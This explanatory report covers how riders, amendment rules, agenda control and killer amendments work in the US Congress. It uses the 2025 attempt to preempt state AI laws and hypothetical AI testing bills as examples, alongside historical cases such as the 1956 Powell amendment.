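# Riders, wrecking amendments and agenda control in AI legislation

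## How Congress amends bills and decides what gets a vote

In the US Congress, a proposal on one subject often becomes law, or fails, inside a bill about something else. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large tax and spending bill to stop states from enforcing many of their artificial intelligence laws for up to ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment removing the ban, then passed the rest of the bill 51–50. The House accepted the Senate's version 218–214, and President Trump signed it on July 4, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

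The ban was a rider, a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject so that it passes with that bill. The larger bill is called the vehicle. Sponsors of riders prefer must-pass bills, whose failure most legislators consider unacceptable, such as the annual defense policy bill and annual spending bills. The ban was also an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

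A rider's chance of getting through Congress depends on who can change a bill's text at each stage and how many votes the change takes. In the House, the majority party's leaders mostly control the text. In the Senate, control rests roughly with anyone who can assemble 60 votes or is willing to object.

### In committee and on the House floor

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Anderson describes the usual next steps in *When Gatekeeping Works*. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where its members propose changes and decide on them by majority vote. It can send the bill to the full House, with amendments or an entirely new text, or set it aside. Most bills never leave committee. The majority party sets the ratio of committee seats and supplies the chair, so a bill its members dislike seldom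 even gets a markup.

The House may debate a different text from the one the committee approved. The Rules Committee, a separate panel of nine majority and four minority members that works closely with the majority's leaders, can post its own version. That version may merge several bills or change the one the first committee approved. This is about the easiest way to add a rider, because the provision arrives as part of the bill and nobody has to win a separate vote on it.

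From there a bill usually takes one of two routes. The more common is suspension of the rules, which the Speaker controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Considering Legislation on the House Floor* explains that this procedure allows 40 minutes of debate, no amendments from the floor, and a single vote that needs a two-thirds majority. Leaders can still add text because the motion can include changes to the bill, but just over a third of the members voting can defeat the motion. A provision that splits the parties will therefore rarely pass this way.

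Major bills more often need a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms for debating and amending one bill. The Rules Committee writes it and the House adopts it by simple majority. A closed rule allows no floor amendments. An open rule allows any amendment that complies with the House's standing rules, but open rules have nearly disappeared. According to an American University guide, as it stood in early 2025, there had been none since the 2015–16 Congress. The usual form is the structured rule, which lets members offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee has picked and printed in advance.

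The Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains how the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments reach the floor. Members file their amendments by a deadline, and the committee gives preference to those with at least 20 Democratic and 20 Republican backers. Each amendment it admits has a named sponsor, typically gets ten minutes of debate, and cannot be amended further. The House then adopts or rejects it by majority vote. Some special rules also let the chair of the committee in charge of the bill combine many amendments into a package that gets a single vote, so an amendment that might have lost on its own can pass.

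House rules also require an amendment to be germane, a stricter test than relevance. The amendment has to stay on the subject of the text it would change, so a clause on chatbots would fail the test in a highway bill. But a special rule almost always protects the amendments it admits from germaneness objections, and the requirement does not block a second subject already in the base text. It therefore restrains ordinary members much more than it restrains the leadership. In the 2023–24 Congress, the Rules Committee announced that it would give no floor time to non-germane amendments, which left members almost no way to add a rider from the floor.

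Taking a rider out is hard too, even when a majority of the House dislikes it. If the leadership's text contains a rider, members can strike it on the floor only if the Rules Committee allows an amendment to do so. Otherwise they have to vote down either the special rule or the motion that ends debate on it. Defeating the motion would give opponents an hour to propose different terms, but majority-party members almost never vote against their own leaders on it. The minority gets one last motion, to send the bill back to committee, and it usually fails. Members then vote on the whole bill, including the rider.

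Party leaders have a reason for such tight control. LegBranch's *Special House rules explained* notes that under an open rule, members can offer amendments that the bill's backers regard as attempts to defeat it, or that force the other party into politically damaging votes. Anderson examined minority-party amendments that restrictive rules had blocked in 2021 and judged many of them to be stalling tactics. But this finding covers only one year under one majority, and a sincere amendment can look like a stalling tactic to the people it inconveniences.

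### On the Senate floor

Senators have far more freedom than House members, and Senate leaders have less than House leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* explains that no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill. Opponents can filibuster by continuing to talk, or by threatening to. The formal way to stop them is cloture, a vote to limit further debate that takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Passing the bill takes only a simple majority, but overcoming a filibuster to reach that vote takes 60. Supporters may also need 60 votes earlier, because senators can filibuster the motion to take the bill up.

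By custom, the Senate majority leader makes the motion to take up a bill. A senator can place a bill directly on the calendar without committee approval and still wait indefinitely for the leader to call it up.

All this is slow, so the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, in which a senator proposes a course of action and it happens if no one objects. The party offices email proposals to senators' offices beforehand, and a senator who signals an objection then has placed a "hold". One senator cannot defeat a bill this way, but can force its backers to spend days of floor time on it, which is often enough to stop a minor bill.

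Senate amendments generally need not be germane, so a senator may offer an AI provision as an amendment to a fisheries bill. In theory, this makes the Senate floor the natural place to add a rider. Amendments must be germane, however, on general spending bills, budget measures and any bill after cloture, and wherever a statute or an agreement among senators requires it.

The majority leader can close the Senate amendment process to other senators. Only three to eleven amendments can be pending at once, depending on their form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Amending Process in the Senate*. The presiding officer recognizes the leader first, so the leader can fill every slot. Senators call this "filling the tree", after the branching diagrams that show the slots. By 2014, leaders were routinely doing this on major bills, according to Wallner's *The Senate Amendment Process*.

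Senators then have to bargain for permission to offer amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Unanimous Consent Agreements* reprints the deal reached on October 10, 2025 over the annual defense bill. The deal listed 17 amendments for separate votes, each needing 60 votes to pass. It put another 48 into a single package, allowed no further amendments, and required 60 votes to pass the bill itself.

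Wallner argues that senators accept a 60-vote threshold for their amendments because the leader will otherwise give them no vote at all, even though the threshold all but guarantees defeat. The Congressional Research Service describes the threshold more mildly, as a way to protect a minority that could have insisted on cloture anyway and to save everyone time. The milder explanation seems about right for riders, since a non-germane amendment is out of order after cloture. The sponsor of a germane amendment gives up more, because after cloture the amendment could in principle have passed with a simple majority.

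Reconciliation bills don't need to meet the 60-vote threshold. Reconciliation is a budget procedure with a legal time limit on debate, so the Senate can pass a bill by simple majority. The 2025 tax and spending bill used this procedure, which allowed it to pass 51–50 with the vice president breaking the tie.

### Settling on one text

Both chambers must pass a bill in identical words. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* describes two ways to do this. The older one is a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a compromise that a majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve. The House and Senate then vote on the compromise, called the conference report, and cannot amend it. As safeguards, the Senate has a procedure for striking material that goes beyond what the chambers disagreed about, and the House has one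 for rejecting provisions that would not have been germane in the House. Congress once held dozens of conferences in each two-year term, but recently it has held fewer than five.

The chambers now more often send a bill back and forth. Each gets one chance to amend the other's amendments, and then one must accept the other's version or the bill dies.

Members could keep rewriting the text during this exchange, but leaders have ways to prevent it. When the House adopts a special rule, that same vote can also accept the Senate's text. In the Senate, a House amendment is open to change, unlike a conference report, but the leader can prevent changes by filling the tree again, as Rybicki (2022) points out in *Amendments Between the Houses*. Leaders can thus present a negotiated text that everyone else can only accept or reject. A provision that neither chamber has voted on separately can enter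 at this point, and a member who objects to it has to weigh it against the rest of the bill.

Because both chambers must pass the same bill, the Senate sometimes takes up an available House bill on one subject and amends it to include provisions on another. Both chambers may be content with this, so using an unrelated bill is not by itself evidence that anyone is being outmaneuvered.

### Wrecking, killer and weakening amendments

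Opponents can also defeat a bill by amending it. Consider a hypothetical chamber of 100 members that decides everything by simple majority. A bill before it would require developers of the largest AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and would leave state laws in place. Fifty-five members support the bill and 45 oppose it.

An opponent moves to add a clause overriding all state laws on AI. The 45 opponents vote for the clause, and so do eight supporters of the bill who like uniform rules, so it passes 53–47. But twelve other supporters come from states with their own AI laws and will not vote to override them, so the amended bill fails 43–57 on the final vote. The clause is a killer amendment because adopting it defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed.

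It was also a wrecking amendment, which is one offered in order to defeat a bill or its purpose, whether or not it works. An amendment can be one kind without being the other. If ten of the 45 opponents wanted uniform rules enough to vote for the amended bill, it would pass 53–47, and the wrecking amendment would not be a killer amendment. If the votes stayed as they were but one of the eight friendly members had proposed the clause in good faith, it would still kill the bill, but it would not be a wrecking amendment.

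A weakening amendment reduces what a bill does but leaves it able to pass. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to test their systems and publish the results, and a member proposes that they send the results to a federal agency in confidence instead. The change disappoints a few supporters but wins over a few opponents, and the bill passes 58–42. The public learns less, but the tests still happen. If the amendment instead let each developer decide whether to test at all, the bill might still pass but would achieve almost nothing. If the member intended that result, the amendment was also a wrecking amendment. That intent can be hard for outsiders to identify because members do not usually state it.

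### What Congress has enacted on AI

By December 2026 Congress had still enacted no general law on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal statute that established broad powers to regulate the technology or prohibited it; recent Congresses had mostly passed narrower provisions. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) found that there was still no general law in April 2026. In December, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) treated a federal standard as a possibility for the newly elected Congress. Members had introduced dozens of bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

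In 2025, more than 40 states introduced about 250 bills on government use of AI alone, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

That imbalance is why state laws became the main point of dispute. There is no general federal statute to amend or repeal, so anyone who wants fewer AI rules, or a single set of them, has to target state laws, and overriding those across the board takes an act of Congress. President Trump instead signed an executive order in December 2025, under which the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). House Republicans also tried and failed to add the ban to the annual defense bill in late 2025, and in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for preemption, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

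Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state lines and that, in the words of Trump's order, the country needs one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones". Opponents answer that blocking state laws without a federal replacement leaves people unprotected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who offered the amendment against the 2025 ban, told MeriTalk that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

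## How an amendment can defeat a bill that had a majority

A killer amendment needs three majorities that seem to contradict one another. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out the conditions:

1. A majority prefers the bill to the status quo, meaning current law.
2. A majority prefers the amended bill to the bill.
3. A majority prefers the status quo to the amended bill.

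If the bill would have lost to current law anyway, the amendment did not cause its defeat. If most members vote for the original text, the amendment fails. If the amended bill still beats current law, the amendment has only changed the bill, often by weakening it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 may be an example of this last case. *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, a post on the law blog Volokh Conspiracy, mentions the common suggestion that the sponsors of the Act's ban on sex discrimination hoped to defeat the Act. Their motive is still disputed, but the Act passed with the ban in it.

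It is usually hard to confirm that a bill had a majority before members amended it, because they seldom get to vote on the original text afterward.

### A cycle among three options

Together, these conditions form a voting cycle in which the bill beats the status quo, the status quo beats the amended bill, and the amended bill beats the original bill. Each legislator can still rank the three options consistently, because the cycle appears only when their votes are added up.

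In another example, a chamber of 100 members considers a bill on testing AI models and an amendment that would preempt state AI laws.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
| 35 | Amended bill | Bill | Status quo |
| 25 | Status quo | Amended bill | Bill |

The 40 want testing but would rather have no federal law than lose the state laws. The 35 want testing and a single set of national rules. The 25 oppose federal testing rules, but if any pass, they would want the state rules removed in exchange.

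Suppose everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of two options they prefer. The bill beats the status quo 75–25, the amended bill beats the bill 60–40, and the status quo beats the amended bill 65–35. Legislatures normally vote on amendments before final passage, so the amendment passes 60–40 and the amended bill then fails 35–65. The status quo remains, even though three-quarters of the chamber preferred the original bill.

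Voting in a different order would change the result. If members first chose between the bill and the status quo, and then between the winner and the amended bill, preemption and testing would both become law. If they first chose between the amended bill and the status quo, and then between the winner and the original bill, the original bill would pass.

### How supporters can save the bill

The 35 voted for their favorite option and got their least favorite. If they had thought ahead to the next vote, they would have seen that the amended bill could not pass, so voting for the amendment was in effect voting for the status quo.

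They can do better by voting strategically, which means voting against an immediate preference to get a better final result. Much of the literature calls this "sophisticated voting". If all 35 vote against the amendment, it fails 25–75 and the bill passes 75–25, which gives them their second choice. Ten of them would be enough, because an amendment fails on a tie.

In a chamber that works by simple majority, a majority that prefers a bill to the status quo can vote down any amendment that would sink it. Theory therefore suggests that killer amendments should always fail, yet a few have succeeded, and Jenkins and Munger begin *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) with this puzzle. Such successes seem to be very rare, since Wilkerson examined 76 alleged killer amendments in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999) and could not attribute any bill's defeat to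 them.

### Why the tactic usually needs a second issue

Suppose members disagree only about how strict the testing rules should be, and each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own position. If they are lined up from least to most strict, the member in the middle is on the winning side of every vote, ties aside. That member's ranking of the proposals cannot run in a circle, so the majority's cannot either. If the middle member prefers a stricter version to the bill, and the bill to current law, the amendment to make the bill stricter will be adopted and the amended bill will pass.

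The 40 and the 35 agree about testing, so they form a majority of 75 as long as the vote is about testing. The preemption amendment splits them because it makes them vote on state laws, which they disagree about.

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for this kind of maneuver. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker 1984) describes it as the art of political strategy, particularly the invention, revision and elimination of alternatives. It differs from persuasion because the opponents in the 100-member chamber find an option that splits the other side without changing anyone's mind.

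Riker's own example is the choice of a method for electing the US president at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. The delegates adopted the first proposal, election by the national legislature, three times, and it was still in the penultimate draft. Opponents, who feared a president dependent on the legislature, kept inventing substitutes. The delegates eventually adopted one in which each state legislature decided how to choose its electors, and the House of Representatives chose the president if no candidate had a majority. Riker argues that some of the methods under discussion were in a cycle, so a losing side had good reason to keep looking for another option.

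In theory, majority votes usually cycle when a decision involves several issues. *Minority Rights in Majoritarian Institutions* (Roust 2005) summarizes the main proofs that, for almost any set of preferences over several issues, every policy loses to some other policy in a majority vote. Someone with full control over the sequence of proposals could often lead sincere voters from any starting point to any result. In later models, strategic voting reduces this power but does not eliminate it.

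Legislatures are less chaotic than these theorems can make them sound. The theorems cover every policy that anyone could propose, while a killer amendment requires a cycle among three particular texts. An opponent has to find a clause that divides the bill's supporters in the right proportions and then get a vote on it. Leaders who see the danger may be able to refuse that vote.

### Killing a bill on a single issue

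In one exception, both extremes vote together against the middle. This can happen on a single issue because some members vote against their own preferences to wreck the bill.

Suppose 30 of the 100 members most want to require government licenses for large AI models but would accept the testing bill. Another 45 like the testing bill best and would rather keep current law than have licenses. The remaining 25 want no new rules and dislike licenses most. If everyone votes sincerely, an amendment adding licenses fails 30–70. But if the 25 opponents of new rules vote for it, it passes 55–45. They then join the 45 who prefer the testing bill to defeat the amended bill, 30–70.

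Just five of the 30 could still have prevented this by giving up their favorite policy for one vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found some voting of this kind in Congress, but little systematic evidence that it was frequent.

Whether the tactic is unfair depends partly on which kind of killer amendment is used. *The Real Reason for Loopholes* defends it by arguing that in a cycle, no option has a better claim than the others to be what the legislature wants. A majority preferred the original bill to current law, but majorities also preferred current law to the amended bill and the amended bill to the original. This defense is partly right, but in the preemption example the original bill was the first or second choice of 75 members, more than either alternative, and its one loss was the narrowest of the three. The defense fails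 in the licensing example, because the testing bill would have beaten both alternatives in sincere votes. There was no cycle until the 25 misrepresented what they wanted.

Members at one extreme can also defeat a bill by refusing half measures. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) introduced political scientists to an existing statistical model for cases where people with opposing views respond the same way for opposite reasons. They devised a better way to estimate the model and applied it to votes in the US Congress of 2019–20. They note that ideologically extreme House members sometimes reject a bill that moves policy in their direction because it does not move it far enough. An amendment that seems only to weaken a bill could therefore defeat it. In the licensing example, if the moderates and opponents combine to water down the testing rules and the 30 withdraw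 their support in response, the bill is left with 45 votes.

In the US Senate, an amendment can also defeat a bill by leaving it short of the 60 votes needed for cloture, the procedure for ending debate. *Sophisticated Voting in Supermajoritarian Settings* examines how vetoes and cloture can make strategic voting differ from sincere voting even when only one issue is at stake. Suppose 62 senators would vote to end debate on a testing bill, and 52 would like it to be stricter. The 52 amend it, but only 57 senators will vote to end debate on the stricter version, so it fails despite having a majority. The bill's supporters therefore need to keep 60 votes rather than just 51, which may be another reason for the agreements that require 60 votes for each amendment.

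### Why supporters may let the bill die

To vote strategically, members must know or guess what their colleagues will do next. The 35 in the preemption example may not believe that the 40 would abandon the amended bill. The 40 have an incentive to say they would, even if they would not, because the threat helps keep preemption out.

Ignoring the threat is sensible when the amended bill is likely enough to pass. Suppose one of the 35 values the amended bill at 1, the status quo at 0 and the original bill at *u*. Let *p* be the chance that the amended bill passes, and assume that the original is certain to pass. If this member's vote decides whether the amendment is adopted, supporting it is worth *p* on average and opposing it is worth *u*, so the member should support it whenever *p* is greater than *u*. A member who values the original bill at 0.8 should vote against the amendment unless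 the amended bill has a better than 80% chance of passing. One who values it at 0.2 can reasonably risk losing the bill for a one-in-three chance of getting preemption too.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that uncertainty explains much in Congress, because party leaders and senior colleagues can warn members about dangerous amendments. That seems plausible for a well-known dispute, but less so for a new subject on which members have few past votes to guide them. Even complete information may not be enough to make most people vote strategically. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Endogenous choice of amendment agendas*, all participants knew each other's preferences, but only 47% fitted the strategic model, while 26% fitted the sincere one. Legislators have professional vote-counters to help them, so their figures could be quite different.

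The better explanation for why some members don't vote strategically is probably that they also have to answer to voters. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, start from the Powell amendment, a 1956 House proposal to deny school-construction money to states that defied Supreme Court rulings on desegregation. Some members apparently voted strategically on it, while others who were just as able to do so did not. In their model, a legislator weighs a vote's effect on policy against the credit or blame it will bring at home. The choice depends on what the legislator believes about opinion in the chamber and at home.

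A member who favors desegregation but votes against the amendment has a good explanation, but it takes several steps. The amendment would have driven away other supporters, the amended bill would have failed, and the schools would have received nothing. A challenger needs only to say that the member voted against desegregation. Finocchiaro and Jenkins attribute all the successful killer amendments that scholars had previously documented to members' fear of losing their constituents' trust in this way.

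A related problem is who should take the unpopular vote. Only ten of the 35 have to oppose the amendment, and each would prefer that ten others did it. Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, summarize an earlier model in which legislators care about policy and about how they are seen to vote. The model lets members change their votes after seeing how others have voted, as most legislatures do. Its only possible equilibrium is one in which each member votes as if unable to affect the result. Milyo and Groseclose's 2011 working paper of the same title considers a rule under which members vote once each in a fixed order. An option then wins exactly when a majority prefers it as policy, and strategic voting becomes frequent. Intuitively, a member late in the order can find that the bill depends on their vote and that no one is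 left to cast the unpopular vote instead.

The model's prediction for ordinary voting is too strong if taken literally, since party leaders do sometimes persuade members to take a hard vote. It is hard to tell from voting records how often they succeed. Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated sincerity*, showed that when members have complete information and choose the proposals themselves, strategic votes can look identical to sincere ones. This could happen, for example, if nobody offers an amendment that others are sure to see through.

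### Which AI issues could kill a bill

Jenkins and Munger used the constituent-trust explanation to work out where killer amendments are likely to succeed. By Finocchiaro and Jenkins's account, the issue should split the majority party, and probably the minority too. Constituents should care enough about it to watch how their representatives vote, and it should be "easy", meaning that people can react to it without following politics or knowing the details. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* found that the amendment concerned race in every successful case known in 2003. Finocchiaro and Jenkins later added suspected cases on other subjects, including abortion and labor rules.

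Nobody appears to have tested these signs on AI bills, so how they would apply is a matter of judgment. Child safety is the obvious subject for a killer amendment. Few members would want to explain a vote against protecting children from chatbots, and saying that the amendment endangered a bill on model testing would not help much. The amendment would therefore be likely to pass, but to defeat the bill it must also drive away some of the bill's supporters. A popular clause with no serious drawback would more likely help the bill pass. A more dangerous amendment would combine child safety with something part of the majority cannot accept, such as a requirement that all users prove their age, which supporters worried about privacy might refuse to vote for.

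Preemption fits the signs less well. It does divide Republicans, and Senator Blackburn led the 2025 amendment against a ban that others in her party had put forward. But a member who privately wants preemption can vote against it and easily defend that vote at home by saying that states should be free to protect their own citizens. The Senate's 99–1 vote is some evidence of this, although senators also tend to join the winning side once the result is clear. Supporters of a popular AI bill may therefore be able to vote down an amendment adding preemption without political risk.

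An amendment *removing* preemption could be more dangerous. Suppose a bill has a majority only because some members accepted testing rules in return for a single national standard. If the preemption clause were struck, those members would abandon the bill. To prevent this, members who dislike preemption would have to vote to keep it, then tell voters at home that they had overridden the state's laws for the sake of a larger deal. That is much closer to the situation in which strategic voting has failed before.

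Most of the technical content of AI bills seems poorly suited to this tactic. Hardly any voter will punish a representative over how much computing power brings a model under the rules, or which agency receives the test results, so members are free to vote strategically on such points. Amendments to these provisions can still do a lot of damage, but they are more likely to weaken a bill than to kill it. Voters would immediately understand a dispute over political bias in chatbots, but that issue would probably set the parties against each other and leave the majority party united.

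### Amendments that save a bill

A divisive clause can also rescue a bill. A saving amendment makes a bill that would have lost to the status quo beat it. As with a killer amendment, the bill's new vote total is its original votes, minus the supporters who leave because of the change, plus the opponents who come over.

In another hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 45 want the testing bill without preemption but would accept it with preemption rather than get nothing. Twenty more will support testing only if it comes with preemption. The last 35 want no federal rules, and dislike the amended bill most because it would also override the states. The original bill would fail 45–55, while the amended one would pass 65–35.

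Saving the bill again requires strategic voting, but in the opposite direction, because the 45 have to vote for a clause they dislike. If everyone votes sincerely on the amendment, the 45 join the 35 to defeat it 80–20, and the bill then dies. The 45 may hesitate for the same reasons as before. They may suspect that the 20 are bluffing and would settle for less, and they may not want to explain to voters at home why they supported preemption.

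## How often amendments have killed bills

Scholars have found very few bills that an amendment clearly killed. When Finocchiaro and Jenkins began a systematic search, scholars had identified five likely cases in the whole history of Congress, more or less by accident. The oldest was the Wilmot Proviso of the 1840s, which would have banned slavery in land acquired from Mexico. The DePew amendment, from the early 1900s, would have added federal supervision of elections to a plan for voters to choose senators directly. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* added two cases from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. In one, Senator Charles Sumner tried to attach civil rights protections to an amnesty for former Confederates. The other was an amendment to a bill to give money to the College of William and Mary in Virginia.

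The college's bill is unusually good evidence because members voted on its original text two months after the amendment killed it. For most suspected killer amendments there is no such vote, so scholars have to infer whether the original bill had a majority. They have argued longest about the fifth case, the Powell amendment of 1956.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House considered a bill to help states pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a New York Democrat, proposed to deny the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's decisions, including its 1954 ruling against segregated public schools. The House adopted his amendment 225–192 on July 5, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* on Voteview, an online record of congressional votes. The House defeated the amended bill 194–224 the same day.

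Powell probably wanted the amendment for its own sake. *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, describes him as slower than William Dawson, another Black congressman, to praise President Truman's civil rights record. If he was sincere, this was not a wrecking amendment, though some who voted for it may have hoped to wreck the bill. *Powell's Amendments*, a 1963 Harvard Crimson article, describes a familiar "game" in which conservative Republicans cheerfully supported Powell's amendments, which forced southerners to vote against the bills.

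Riker gave two accounts of the 1956 votes, and *Assuming irrational actors* (Mackie 2003) summarizes and disputes both. In the first, either the House's preferences naturally formed a cycle or the opponents of school aid voted strategically for the amendment. In the second, Riker dropped the natural cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted. He then had to explain why members who favored both school aid and desegregation didn't save the aid by voting against the amendment, and he answered that their constituents would not let them.

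Both accounts depend on the assumption that the bill had a majority before Powell amended it. With the same 418 members voting, the original bill would have needed 16 more votes to pass than the amended bill received. Riker thought southern Democrats would have supplied them. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, John Gilmour, and Mackie questioned this assumption. If most southerners opposed federal school aid anyway, the amendment only gave them another reason to vote no.

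Mackie's second objection is that when school aid and desegregation came up again in 1957, the members who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 did so, opposing the desegregation amendment. Mackie concludes that this "destroys" Riker's later account, which seems too strong. Members had just seen a bill with the amendment fail, so a vote against the amendment was easier to explain, and 1957 was not an election year. But the votes do suggest that fear of constituents constrains members less than Riker claimed. The House still killed the 1957 school aid bill by striking its enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force, according to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*.

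The best evidence for Riker appeared in 2003, when Lawrence Evans and three colleagues presented whip counts from the period. A whip count is a private poll in which party leaders ask their members how they intend to vote. Evans (2012), in *Archival Sources*, traces the Democratic counts for 1955–61 to the papers of Carl Albert, then the party's whip. Many southern Democrats had said they would vote for the school bill, or were leaning toward doing so, if it came up without the amendment. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, there were enough of them to pass it easily.

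What members tell a whip may not match how they vote. William & Mary, where Evans ran the project, describes a bill on which leaders took about three polls, and a member might answer "undecided" twice and then refuse. A southern Democrat in 1956 could have promised support because he expected Powell's amendment to give him an excuse to vote no. Still, the bill was only 16 votes short, so the counts could be wrong about a fair number of members and Riker would still be right. On balance, the amendment probably killed the bill.

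Such an amendment did not always have that effect. In May 1960 the House voted 218–181 to add a similar one to another school construction bill (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*). That bill is not on Finocchiaro and Jenkins's list of measures that the House amended by recorded vote and then defeated, so the House evidently did not vote it down. Democrats had won many northern seats in 1958, and supporters of school aid may no longer have needed southern votes.

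### Seventy-six alleged killers

Wilkerson made the first systematic attempt to find out how common killer amendments are, using the 103rd and 104th Congresses (1993 to 1996). Democrats controlled the first and Republicans the second. He collected 76 amendments that members had identified as killers, then used archival sources to trace how each had affected its bill.

He also wanted to know whether members had voted strategically on them. To estimate how they would have voted sincerely, he used NOMINATE, a statistical procedure by Poole and Rosenthal. It places every member of Congress on a map based only on voting records, so that members who vote together more often are closer together. The first, horizontal dimension mostly corresponds to the division between liberals and conservatives. The second, vertical dimension captures disagreements that cut across that division, which in the 1950s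 were largely about civil rights.

For each vote, the procedure then finds the cutting line, the straight line across the map that best separates the members who voted yes from those who voted no. A few members nearly always fall on the wrong side of it. This means little if they are close to the line, because they could easily have voted either way. A no vote from a member far on the yes side is more interesting, and if the vote is on an alleged killer amendment, strategic voting is one possible explanation.

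Wilkerson could identify very little strategic voting, and he found no bill whose defeat he could blame on any of the 76 amendments. If supporters had saved the bills by voting strategically, he should have found more strategic votes. More likely, most of the 76 were never much of a threat. Calling an amendment a killer helps persuade colleagues to oppose it, and the accuser loses nothing by doing so.

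His test for strategic voting can miss groups that vote strategically often. NOMINATE estimates members' positions from the votes they cast, so if a group votes strategically often enough, its estimated position will already reflect that. The finding about the bills' fates does not depend on these estimates and is the stronger of the two.

### Fifty-two years of House votes

Finocchiaro and Jenkins started with defeated bills rather than members' accusations, then looked for amendments that might have caused the defeats. In the 2006 version of their study, they examined every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures (95 bills and 39 resolutions) that had lost on final passage. The House had adopted an amendment by recorded vote to only 26 of them, so no amendment of that kind could have defeated the other 108.

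The study has little evidence from before 1971. Until the early 1970s, House rules did not allow recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which the House meets to debate and amend most major bills. Only one of the 26 measures, the 1956 school bill, dates from before 1971, so the study in effect covers 34 years and one earlier vote.

A killer amendment usually works by bringing in a second issue, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins next looked for signs of one. For each amendment and each final vote, they tested whether members' positions on each of the map's two dimensions helped to explain how they voted. Six measures dropped out:

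- On two, only the first dimension mattered on both votes, which suggests that the amendment had simply made the bill stronger or weaker.
- On one, a measure on aid to Nicaragua, the second dimension mattered for the amendment but not for final passage.
- On three, neither dimension explained the amendment vote. In two of these cases almost everyone had voted for the amendment.

For the remaining 20, they compared how well the map predicted the votes on the amendment and on final passage. Members have no reason to vote strategically on final passage, because nothing follows it. On a killer amendment, some members may vote strategically while others don't, so the map should predict that vote less well. The Powell amendment fits this pattern, with the map correctly predicting 78.5% of individual votes on the amendment and 86.7% on the bill.

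They also compared cutting lines. If an amendment only makes a bill more liberal or more conservative, roughly the same coalitions should form on both votes, and the two lines should be nearly parallel, as they were for a forestry bill in the late 1990s, whose lines were 0.2 degrees apart. If an amendment divides the bill's supporters over something new, the lines should cross and split the members into four groups, including one that votes for the amendment and against the bill and another that does the reverse. The lines for the Powell amendment and the school bill were about 30 degrees apart. Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for lines that were at least 20 to 25 degrees apart and crossed among the members, not at the edge of the map.

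They rated one case, the Powell amendment, "likely", seven "possible" and twelve "unlikely". For the seven, they searched the debates and press coverage of the time for signs of a divided majority party and a subject that voters cared about and could easily understand. Three of the seven looked unconvincing. In 1974 the House had required an advisory referendum on a convention center in Washington, which was unlikely to alarm voters across the country. A 1979 budget measure had failed late at night with members absent, and a 2004 budget bill had lacked the votes before anyone amended it.

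That left four, or five with the Powell amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins do not list the four together, but their discussion points to those below. The last column shows how many opponents would have had to switch sides for the bill to pass, assuming the same members voted.

| Year | Bill | Suspected killer amendment | Final vote | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | School construction aid | No money for states that defied the Supreme Court | 194–224 | 16 |
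| 1974 | Sugar program | Wage rules for field workers | 175–209 | 18 |
| 1977 | Budget targets for 1978 | More defense spending | 84–320 | 119 |
| 1982 | Budget resolution for 1983 | Money moved from defense to health care | 159–265 | Not comparable |
| 1983 | Treasury and postal spending | Limits on abortion coverage for federal employees | 141–259 | 60 |

The sugar bill is the most convincing of the new cases. Two Michigan Democrats proposed the wage rules, which divided their party's labor wing from its southern conservatives. The chair of the Agriculture Committee warned the House that the amendments were "dangerous" and would turn a sugar program into a social welfare program. The House adopted them anyway. Contemporary accounts suggest that some Republicans then refused to support the bill, which failed by only 18 votes.

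There is also a decent case that an amendment killed the 1983 spending bill. The abortion amendment passed 226–182, and some liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported the bill abandoned it. One member said afterward that the bill would have passed with the votes of the "pro-choice people". It needed sixty more votes, which is a lot, but 182 members had opposed the amendment, so the claim is plausible.

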